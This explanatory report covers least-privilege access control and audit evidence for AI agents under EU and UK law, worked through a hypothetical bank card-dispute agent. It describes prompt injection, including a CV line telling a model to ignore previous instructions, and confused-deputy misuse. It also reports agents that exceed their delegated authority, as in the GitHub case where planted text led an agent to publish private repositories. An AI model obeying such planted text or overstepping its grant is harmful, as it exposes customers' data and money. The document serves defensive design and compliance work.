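# Least-Privilege Access Control and Evidence of Correct Behaviour for AI Agents in Regulated Environments

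## What least privilege and evidence mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling software tools. An agent that works inside a bank, a hospital or a drug company reads protected data and takes actions with legal effect, such as paying out money or changing a patient's record. Least-privilege access control means giving the agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Evidence of correct behaviour means the records and test results an organisation uses to show auditors, and regulators who require proof, what the agent did and whether it acted correctly.

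Both ideas are much older than language models, and there is wide agreement that they apply to agents. The companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists ten principles, beginning with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability. How to apply them is less clear. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent could log its actions in a way that others can verify.

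### How a tool call reaches a service

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and which arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes "issue refunds for a lost order" as an example. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a request to a program or service, with arguments, such as "refund £40 to account X".

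At that point no money has moved. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The application around the model receives the request, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or writes its final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. For a few tools, such as web search, the model's vendor instead runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees the call only after it has finished.

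Access control can be applied to an agent's tool call after the model requests it and before it takes effect. In that interval, an enforcement point, which is a component outside the model, can compare the call with a policy (the machine-readable rules on what to allow, refuse or send for approval). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centres its review on this interval. It points out that the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A payments system, for example, receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but no information about who wanted the payment or why.

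### The card-dispute agent

At a hypothetical bank, an AI agent handles disputed card payments. A customer uses the bank's app to dispute a payment she does not recognise. The agent reads her transactions and the case documents, decides whether her claim is valid, and writes to her with the result. It can refund up to £100 per dispute without sign-off.

| Tool | What it reads or changes | What the bank intends |
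|---|---|---|
| Look up transactions | Card payments | Only those of the customer whose dispute is in hand |
| Read case file | The customer's account of events, the merchant's reply, attachments from both | Only the dispute in hand |
| Send letter | A letter in the bank's name | Only to that customer |
| Issue refund | Money into the customer's account | Up to £100 per dispute; above that, a person approves first |

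The head of card disputes owns the agent, which means she decides what it may do and answers for the results. Case handlers on her team approve the larger refunds and take over cases that the agent cannot settle. Engineers run the software and can change it. Internal auditors, who do not report to her, test whether the limits work.

The customer starts the task, but the agent acts for the bank and uses the bank's authority. Much of what it reads comes from customers and merchants, who stand to gain or lose money depending on its answer.

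### Two principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. The best known, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper argues that this limits the damage a faulty program can do and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone asks whether a privilege has been misused. For example, if only one agent can call a bank's refund tool, the bank knows which agent to examine when it finds an odd refund.

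Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The system must reliably identify the source of every request, and reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because authority can change in the meantime. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to agents and stresses that every attempt must be checked, not only the first. At the bank, confirming the customer's identity when the case opens is not enough to authorise a refund an hour later, because a case handler may have closed the dispute by then.

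Two more of the eight principles are relevant to agents. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, so that different people can hold them. The bank's sign-off above £100 works this way.

Much of the vocabulary also comes from the 1975 paper. A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold permissions and answer for their use. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the unit of accountability". A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one set of resources, such as reading one customer's transactions. A grant is the set of permissions an agent receives for a task, with its conditions and expiry. A standing privilege is a permission that stays in force between tasks. In delegation, one principal gives part of its authority to another, which then acts on its behalf.

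A tight grant for the dispute agent would cover one customer's transactions, one case file, letters to that customer and refunds of up to £100 in total, and would expire when the case closed. A loose grant would let it read every customer's transactions and pay refunds on any dispute, and would never expire. The agent can do its job under either grant, but the loose one is easier to set up, and the extra access can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

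### Why agents strain both principles

Someone can work out an ordinary program's permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, its developer declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to check that it needs them. An agent has no such code, only a task in plain language, which can change. In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to reach that page and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written a rule allowing just that before the user typed the request, and the rule no longer fits when the user next asks for a summary of the issue.

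The agent also chooses how to reach its goal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that different paths to the same goal may use different resources, so permission for one path may not cover another. The dispute agent may settle one case from the transaction list alone and need three attachments for the next. Access broad enough for the hardest case is more than the easy ones need, and the agent often cannot tell which kind it has until it starts reading.

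*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes an agent that acts with authority delegated by its user from one with its own identity. A user's rights fit the user's whole job. The paper describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with a broad access token belonging to its user. The token gives about 40 tools access to every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change what is stored there. The assistant needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. Text planted in a public repository reportedly led an agent with this kind of access to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A narrow token would have prevented that, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, which was to fix some code.

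The bank could take the same shortcut by running the agent under a case handler's login. The agent could then do whatever the case handler can, including approve refunds above £100, so the sign-off would no longer be a check on the agent.

A different problem arises for complete mediation because one action by an agent can trigger effects in several services, some of them delayed. Zhou and Zhang give two examples: a message still queued after its approval is no longer valid, and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome was unknown. Suppose the payments system issues an £80 refund but times out before confirming it, and the agent tries again. A check that considers each call separately passes both because each is under £100, and the customer receives £160.

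It is sometimes hard to find anything sensible to check. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't be used to tell a refund from a cancelled form. The check has to be made at a point where the action still has a recognisable meaning.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The dispute agent receives the bank's instructions, the customer's story and the merchant's attachments as one run of text. In a prompt injection, material the agent reads contains text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview,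 and the model does so.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly separate. David C doubts that this fix will ever be fully available for language models, which only predict the next piece of text and do not inherently distinguish commands from data. Researchers can reduce the risk by training a model to resist injected commands and by marking untrusted passages, but they cannot eliminate it this way.

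The bank also cannot tell the agent to disregard what merchants write, because the merchant's reply is supposed to affect the decision. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) offers a more useful account of the fault, which is that injected content steers the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. On this account, a merchant may supply facts but not give orders. That distinction is harder to apply than it seems, because agents properly take some instructions from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which is meant to change what an agent does.

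The confused deputy, an older idea, is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It would also write debugging output to any file the user named. A user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite a file the user had no right to touch. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority apart.

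The dispute agent is vulnerable in this way, even without hidden text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to access a resource on behalf of a user who lacks that permission. For example, a customer might ask whether her former husband's card shows the same mysterious payment. If the agent can read every customer's transactions, it may well check his. If it has access only to hers, the lookup fails even if the agent attempts it. David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and therefore recommends limits outside the model. He adds that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

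### Four claims an organisation may have to prove

For an organisation that has to produce evidence, the question of whether an agent behaved properly involves four separate claims: that the agent could do only certain things, that it did certain things, that those things were authorised, and that they were correct. When all four are true, it is easy to offer proof of one as if it were proof of another.

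The £100 limit is a control, a measure that the organisation relies on to meet a requirement and that an auditor can test. Suppose the bank tests it thoroughly and shows that no dispute can go past £100 without sign-off. A customer then complains that her money never came. The agent's letter promised her £80, but the bank kept no records from the payments system. The bank knows from the limit that she did not receive more than £100, but not whether she received £80 or nothing. The letter cannot settle this, because the model could have written it whether or not the payment went through. The bank lacks an action record, which is a stored entry of who did what, under which authority, and with what result.

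A bank can have good records of an action its agent should not have taken. For example, the records may prove that the agent paid an £80 refund at 10:32 on a Tuesday, but the refund was for an old dispute that a case handler had already rejected. The customer had opened a new dispute and attached a document with a line telling the agent to pay the old one too. The call succeeded because the agent's credential covered all disputes.

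AI agents can exceed their authority even when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal's instruction authorised. Only two of the kinds of trigger it distinguishes are malicious, and the rest are ordinary pressures that come with delegated work.

Authorisation determines who may act, but an authorised actor can still take an action that should not go ahead (*Right-to-Act*, 2026). For example, a customer disputes a £60 payment to a company she does not recognise. The bank assigns the dispute to an agent, which reads only her transactions and her file and refunds the payment, which is under its limit. But the company owns her gym, which bills under another name, and she owed the money.

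Wrongly refusing a refund is harder to spot than wrongly paying one. If an agent rejects a genuine claim and sends a courteous letter, it has permission to send the letter, moves no money and reaches no limit. Access control cannot catch this mistake, so somebody has to look at the merits of the case.

Completing a task also does not establish that the agent stayed within the authority delegated to it, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Suppose a bank owes a customer £140, and a fault in the agent's payment limit lets it pay her in full without the required sign-off. The amount is correct, but the agent had no authority to pay it alone. An auditor who checked only whether customers received the right amount would pass this case and leave the faulty limit in place.

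## Duties under AI and data protection law

Two EU laws apply to AI agents in every sector. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and most of its duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which matters much more for the dispute agent, applies to organisations that handle personal data, whatever technology they use.

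The bank pays refunds in pounds, and the UK is outside the EU. British banks follow the UK GDPR, which imposes largely the same duties on access and security as the EU version. The law firm Cooley explains that the EU's AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI's output. We assume here that the bank has customers in Ireland.

### Which agents count as high-risk

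An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or how it is used. Annex I of the Act lists product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, and covers AI that serves as a safety component in products those laws regulate. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and credit.

The Annex III entry closest to the bank's work covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except AI used to detect financial fraud. The dispute agent falls outside this entry because it decides whether a past payment was genuine, not whether anyone can repay a loan. It would probably stay outside even if it flagged customers who seemed to be making false claims, because that is fraud detection.

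This depends on the agent's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). If the bank started using rejected disputes to mark down loan applicants, the agent would be doing part of a credit assessment, and the answer could change.

Suppose the bank also has a lending agent that reads an applicant's account history, calculates a credit score and approves or refuses small loans. This agent is high-risk. It may use the same model as the dispute agent and read the same transactions, and a fault in either could expose the same data. But the Act's logging duty depends on an agent's purpose, not on how much it can access. Agents that answer customers' emails, update addresses or write code for the payments system will usually fall outside the duty too.

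A provider can argue that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that checks whether loan applications are complete might qualify. The lending agent cannot qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to Cooley.

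The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

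Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lending agent launched in November 2027 could run for years without the logs the Act requires. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model, which vendors do often, would count as a significant change.

| Duty | Dispute agent | Lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event recording (Article 12) | Not required | From 2 December 2027 |
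| Keeping logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Not required | From 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight and robustness (Articles 14 and 15) | Not required | From 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, if customers deal with it directly | Since 2 August 2026, if customers deal with it directly |
| GDPR | Applies now | Applies now |

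The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. A bank that builds a lending agent around a vendor's model for its own use is both, so it has both sets of duties.

### What a high-risk agent must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A system must be able to record events that help people notice when it may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and events that the provider and deployer need for their own monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the full text.

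The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The bank could argue that logging the lending agent's final decisions is enough, but such a log wouldn't show that the agent had also opened the account of an applicant's sister. An auditor could reply that opening the wrong account is the kind of event that signals a risk. The wording supports the auditor, but it does not settle how much detail the bank must record.

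Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers what the system can record. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

The words "under its control" matter for agents because a model vendor may hold the only log of some actions, such as a web search it runs for the lending agent on its own servers. A vendor that supplies a general model is not necessarily the provider of the high-risk system, so perhaps neither company has a duty under these two articles to keep that log. The bank would have to secure access to it by contract.

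Deployers must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents (the European Commission's *Article 26*). Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law (*Article 26*), and they keep the logs with the documents those rules already require (Cyberday's *Minimum log retention periods in deployed high risk AI systems*).

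IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have log retention policies. However, they often lack proof that the policies cover the relevant AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Oversight and resistance to attack

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and bring it to a safe halt.

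The article does not require a person to approve each action. The lending agent may refuse a loan on its own, as long as a person can step in. Only biometric identification needs separate confirmation by two people.

Much of Article 14's wording suits a system that makes recommendations, which a person can read and reject, better than it suits an agent. If the lending agent transfers £3,000, the money may have gone before any overseer sees the transfer, and a stop button can prevent only the next one. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to a system's autonomy, which gives the bank a reason to put approval before payment but does not oblige it to do so.

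As evidence of oversight, the IAPP looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It does not consider an organisational chart enough.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it must resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. Prompt injection fits that description, though the Act does not use the term.

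Because no provider can rule out prompt injection, it makes sense to limit what a manipulated agent could do. Article 9, on risk management, also supports this. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. These requirements do not mention permissions, but a provider that gave the lending agent write access to every account would struggle to explain how it had reduced the risk by design.

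### How the GDPR limits an agent's access

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The bank is the controller for the dispute agent, even if a vendor built the agent. Four GDPR provisions together require something close to least privilege, although the regulation does not use that term.

The first is data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. To settle a disputed payment, the agent may need the customer's recent transactions and her earlier payments to the same merchant, but it does not need access to anyone else's account.

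Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build in protection when it chooses its tools, and the default settings must allow only the processing each purpose needs. This duty covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes the data, how long it stores them and how accessible they are. Giving an agent access to every customer's transactions is hard to defend under this article, even if the agent reads only the ones it needs.

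Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised access or disclosure. The standard is not absolute, because the controller may take cost and the state of the art into account. But prompt injection is a well-known risk, and narrowing an agent's permissions is often an inexpensive way to limit the damage.

The accountability rule in Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following these principles and requires it to be able to show that it does. If a regulator asks which records the dispute agent could access last March, the bank needs to be able to answer, even if no customer has complained.

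Together, these provisions restrict an agent's access to personal data more clearly than its power to act. The GDPR has no rule on an agent that moves the bank's own money between the bank's accounts, and it does not set the £100 refund limit. Whether data is necessary is also open to argument. The bank might claim that its agent needs two years of transactions to recognise a customer's habits, and a regulator would have to test that claim by checking how well the agent performs with less data.

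Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which covers the lending agent. Where the article permits such decisions, for instance because a contract requires them, the customer can generally contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

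It is less certain whether the dispute agent's refusal of a £60 claim counts. Sixty pounds is a small sum for many people, but the customer may have a legal right to it. A cautious bank would offer human review of every refusal.

### The Spanish authority's advice on agents

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), published a detailed guide for organisations on how these duties apply to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) calls least privilege the "basic principle" for managing an agent's identity and privileges. The guidance does not bind the bank, but it shows how one regulator reads the GDPR.

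The guide recommends that an organisation define, for each use of personal data, which services and data stores an agent may reach, and then make sure the restrictions work. It suggests credentials that expire, lists of permitted tools, and checks on the arguments in each tool call. One agent should pass privileges to another only in flows the organisation has defined in advance.

In one of its examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the list, which would expose everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one person. The dispute agent faces the same choice when it checks whether a customer has paid a merchant before. A tool that answers yes or no would reveal less than one that returns a year of payments.

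The guide also adapts the Rule of 2, a rule of thumb from browser security. Unless the organisation adds a safeguard such as human supervision, an agent may have no more than two of these three properties: it processes unvetted material, it can access sensitive information, and it can act automatically. The AEPD presents this as a minimum threshold.

The dispute agent breaks the rule because it reads merchants' attachments, sees the customer's transactions, and sends letters and small refunds without sign-off. To comply, the bank could have a person approve every letter and refund. It could also have separate software extract a few fixed fields from each attachment, such as a delivery date, so that the agent never reads the merchant's text. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point for analysis, so the bank might defend the £100 limit by pointing to the small sums and the narrow grant.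 It would need to make that case in its risk assessment.

In October 2026 the AEPD published shorter advice for individuals, *Asistentes y agentes de IA* ("AI assistants and agents"). It tells people to give an agent the minimum access, such as to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and to let it read but not change or delete anything without their approval. It also tells them to avoid "always allow" settings unless they really need them, and to confirm payments and contracts themselves. The advice warns that limits written into an instruction guide the agent but do not replace permissions. The bank would be treating an instruction as a permission if it wrote "never refund more than £100" in the agent's prompt but let the payments system accept any amount.

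The advice for work is that employees should use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and should not connect work email or documents to a personal AI account. Hennis (2026) concludes in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that someone at the employer therefore has to decide which agents to authorise and on what terms.

### Keeping logs without keeping too much

An auditor checking whether the dispute agent read only the right data would ideally have a copy of everything it read. That copy would be a second store of customers' bank records, open to people who never handle disputes. The AEPD notes that an agent's logs contain information about its users and the people whose data it processes, and sometimes about people whose data it should not have accessed. Logs can also accumulate into a profile of the employees who work with the agent.

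Yet the same guide recommends extensive logging to make data traceable, covering the information used in every reasoning process, the sources consulted, and the inputs and outputs of each service. To make a decision repeatable, an organisation would also keep the intermediate data and the settings that control the model's randomness.

The AI Act gives data protection law priority here. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data", and the Omnibus confirms that the Act does not generally affect the GDPR. The GDPR still allows the bank to keep personal data in its logs when a legal obligation requires it, or for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The AEPD accepts security as such an interest if the processing is necessary and proportionate. A customer's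 right to have data erased does not apply where the bank needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim.

From December 2027, the bank can cite its duty under the AI Act to justify keeping the lending agent's logs. It has no such duty for the dispute agent, so it must justify keeping those logs in another way, such as by its need to demonstrate compliance or by banking rules.

In practice, most of the conflict is about what the logs contain and how long the bank keeps them. The AEPD recommends recording only what is essential for traceability and security, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry dates. Where several activities share a component, such as a language model, it suggests that the component record only each request's origin and type. The content would go in a separate log for each activity, under the organisation's own rules.

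For a disputed payment, the log could record that the agent read 38 of the customer's transactions, with a reference to each, while the transactions stayed in the bank's main system. The entry would use a case number instead of the customer's name. Because the bank could still link the number to her, the entry would remain personal data, and she could ask to see it.

However, a reference is useful only while the original stays the same. If the bank later corrects a transaction or deletes an attachment, nobody can reconstruct what the agent saw, and a deleted attachment might have contained the injected instruction that caused a wrong refund. The bank may therefore have good reason to keep exact copies of outside documents for a time, with tighter access than the rest of the log.

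Six months is only the minimum time to keep records, and it would be too short if customers could reopen a dispute after a year. The bank should choose retention periods that fit its cases and write down why, because it may have to defend them to an auditor who wants more data kept and a privacy regulator who wants less.

### What the law leaves open

None of these articles contains a rule specifically for agents. The AI Act applies to agents because its definition of an AI system covers machines with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence their surroundings, but the definition gives no guidance on problems specific to agents.

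Giving a high-risk agent a new tool may mean it has to be assessed again. A high-risk system needs a fresh assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Letting the bank's lending agent change customers' overdraft limits would probably count. Whether adding a tool for reading tax records counts would depend on what the first assessment covered.

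Article 12 does not require logs to identify the authority under which an agent acted, or to include calls that an enforcement point refused. It also does not require logs to be tamper-evident, meaning that later alteration or deletion can be detected. A bank could satisfy the article's wording with a file that its engineers can edit. If the file contains personal data, the GDPR's security duty might rule this out, but only if an editable file is judged inappropriate to the risk.

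## Duties in finance, health care and medicines

The AI Act's logging duty does not apply to the dispute agent, and the GDPR protects customers' data but does not limit how much the agent may pay out. Rules for banks, hospitals and drug manufacturers cover some of what these two laws leave out. Most of these rules predate AI agents and do not mention them. They apply to computer systems, records and the firms responsible for both, so they cover an agent as soon as a firm connects it to such a system.

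### UK finance: the firm answers for its agent

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, regulates AI mainly through two general regimes and has no separate rulebook for it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business.

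On 24 November 2026, the FCA applied both to agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls those risks require, in real time and in stress situations.

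The bank could describe the dispute agent's autonomy by listing its tools and limits. The risks would include prompt injection and wrongly refused claims. One stress situation would be criminals stealing card details from a large retailer, leading 20,000 customers to dispute payments in one weekend. Even if every refund were under £100, the total could approach £2 million before anyone looked at it on Monday. A limit on each dispute would not prevent this, so the bank would also need a daily cap or an alarm.

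The senior manager who answers to the FCA would probably be an executive above the head of card disputes. That executive would still be responsible if the firm bought the agent from a vendor, because the FCA considers that responsibility to stay within the regime even when a firm outsources the system (WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026)).

Customers will have agents too. The FCA expects firms to work out how they would recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and to consider whether to accept payments it instructs. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to grant authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. The bank uses both methods for its own agent, with £100 as the threshold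 between them. If a customer's agent files a dispute, the bank has to establish that the customer authorised it to do so before the bank's own agent opens her records.

A month earlier, on 19 October, the FCA had published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The examples come from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and the schemes in which it helps firms test AI. In a note in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to produce evidence.

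In a press release, Wraight (2026, *Data Quality for AI Governance*) summarises the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Lawyers expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms (Law360, *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*).

The FCA came closest to least privilege in its observations on AI and cyber resilience, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises. Its example guardrails include restricting what a model may do, having a person approve riskier actions, and controlling access to sensitive data and systems. But the observations concern how firms find and fix security weaknesses. A bank could cite them to support giving the dispute agent narrow permissions, but they introduce no new rules or expectations, so a supervisor would find it harder to cite them against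 broad permissions.

Older rules are more exact about records. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. A record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough to prove that she agreed to the payment. So if the dispute agent rejects her claim, the bank needs the evidence behind the rejection as well as the letter.

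She may also complain. The FCA's rules require a bank to keep a record of most complaints for at least three years, and she can generally go to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. A bank that deleted the agent's logs after six months could have to defend a decision it can no longer explain.

### A scale of autonomy

The FCA expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, adapts a five-level academic scale for describing autonomy. Each level is named after the role left to the person.

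| Person's role | What the AI does | In card disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | Summarises a merchant's reply for a case handler |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works through the evidence with the case handler |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Recommends a refund, and the case handler decides |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the person authorises key steps | Prepares a £250 refund for sign-off |
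| Observer | Acts continuously within limits, and the person monitors results | Pays an £80 refund and writes to the customer |

The dispute agent operates at two levels, since a person approves its larger refunds and only observes the smaller ones. It makes more sense to rate each action, because a single rating for the whole agent would describe either the £80 refund or the £250 refund wrongly. Mills similarly says that an agent's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides for itself and where human approval is required. He expects retail finance to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and to put stronger controls on high-value ones.

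By that test, £100 is a crude boundary. A refund is fairly easy to reverse if the customer still has the money in her account. A wrongful refusal may be harder to correct because she may give up, and a refund limit doesn't cover refusals.

Mills sees deeper problems at the observer level, with consent, accountability, auditability and redress. Models can also give different answers to similar questions, and a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Suppose two customers each dispute a £60 gym payment in the same week, and the agent refunds only one of them. The bank would need to show that a difference in the evidence made this fair, which it cannot do if it cannot reconstruct the basis for either decision.

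He also sees limits to human approval. Reviewers may have too many cases or too little information, or may rely too readily on the model's output. Firms have to decide what reviewers see and how to record their challenges.

Few British financial firms use broadly autonomous agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, but most used them to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous agents. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

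The dispute agent does two of those things, so its bank would be among the first and would have no established practice to copy. The survey also found that 94% of the firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Supervisors who ask for evidence will want monitoring results, which a policy document does not contain.

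### Whether the existing rules are enough

Mills concludes that the overall framework "remains sound". Respondents to his review did not ask for a different system, and no firm argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, also says the existing rules are enough.

TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services, told the review that its members needed clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially when unregulated technology companies are involved. Some members wanted the FCA to publish illustrative scenarios, while others wanted further clarification only for clearly defined problems supported by evidence.

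The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* attributes the difficulty to hard-to-navigate guidance scattered across many sources. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced relevant material within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools.

In a report at the start of 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. It called on the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what assurance senior managers should have. The pages from October and November at least partly meet that request. Deloitte quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as conceding that technology moves "much faster" than regulation.

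Looking to the longer term, Mills writes that "full autonomy seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework", and recommends that the FCA monitor the move towards it and adapt. Accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms depend on outside suppliers and other people's agents. He is also concerned about risks that no single firm can see. If thirty banks run dispute agents on the same model, a sentence that tricks one agent may trick them all, and each bank will notice only its own losses.

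The two camps are partly answering different questions. If the dispute agent harms a customer, existing law makes the bank responsible, and a new AI rule would add little. But the law lacks detail on what the bank should do beforehand. The Consumer Duty does not specify whether the agent may have access to every customer's transactions, or whether the bank must log the calls its enforcement point refuses. A senior manager therefore has to take reasonable steps without knowing exactly which ones the regulator would accept as reasonable.

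The FCA may settle this through supervision without changing any rule. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reads the Mills Review as a sign that scrutiny will focus more on whether firms can demonstrate control in practice than on how well a model performed in development. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty to stay as they are, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

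### EU finance: least privilege as a legal duty

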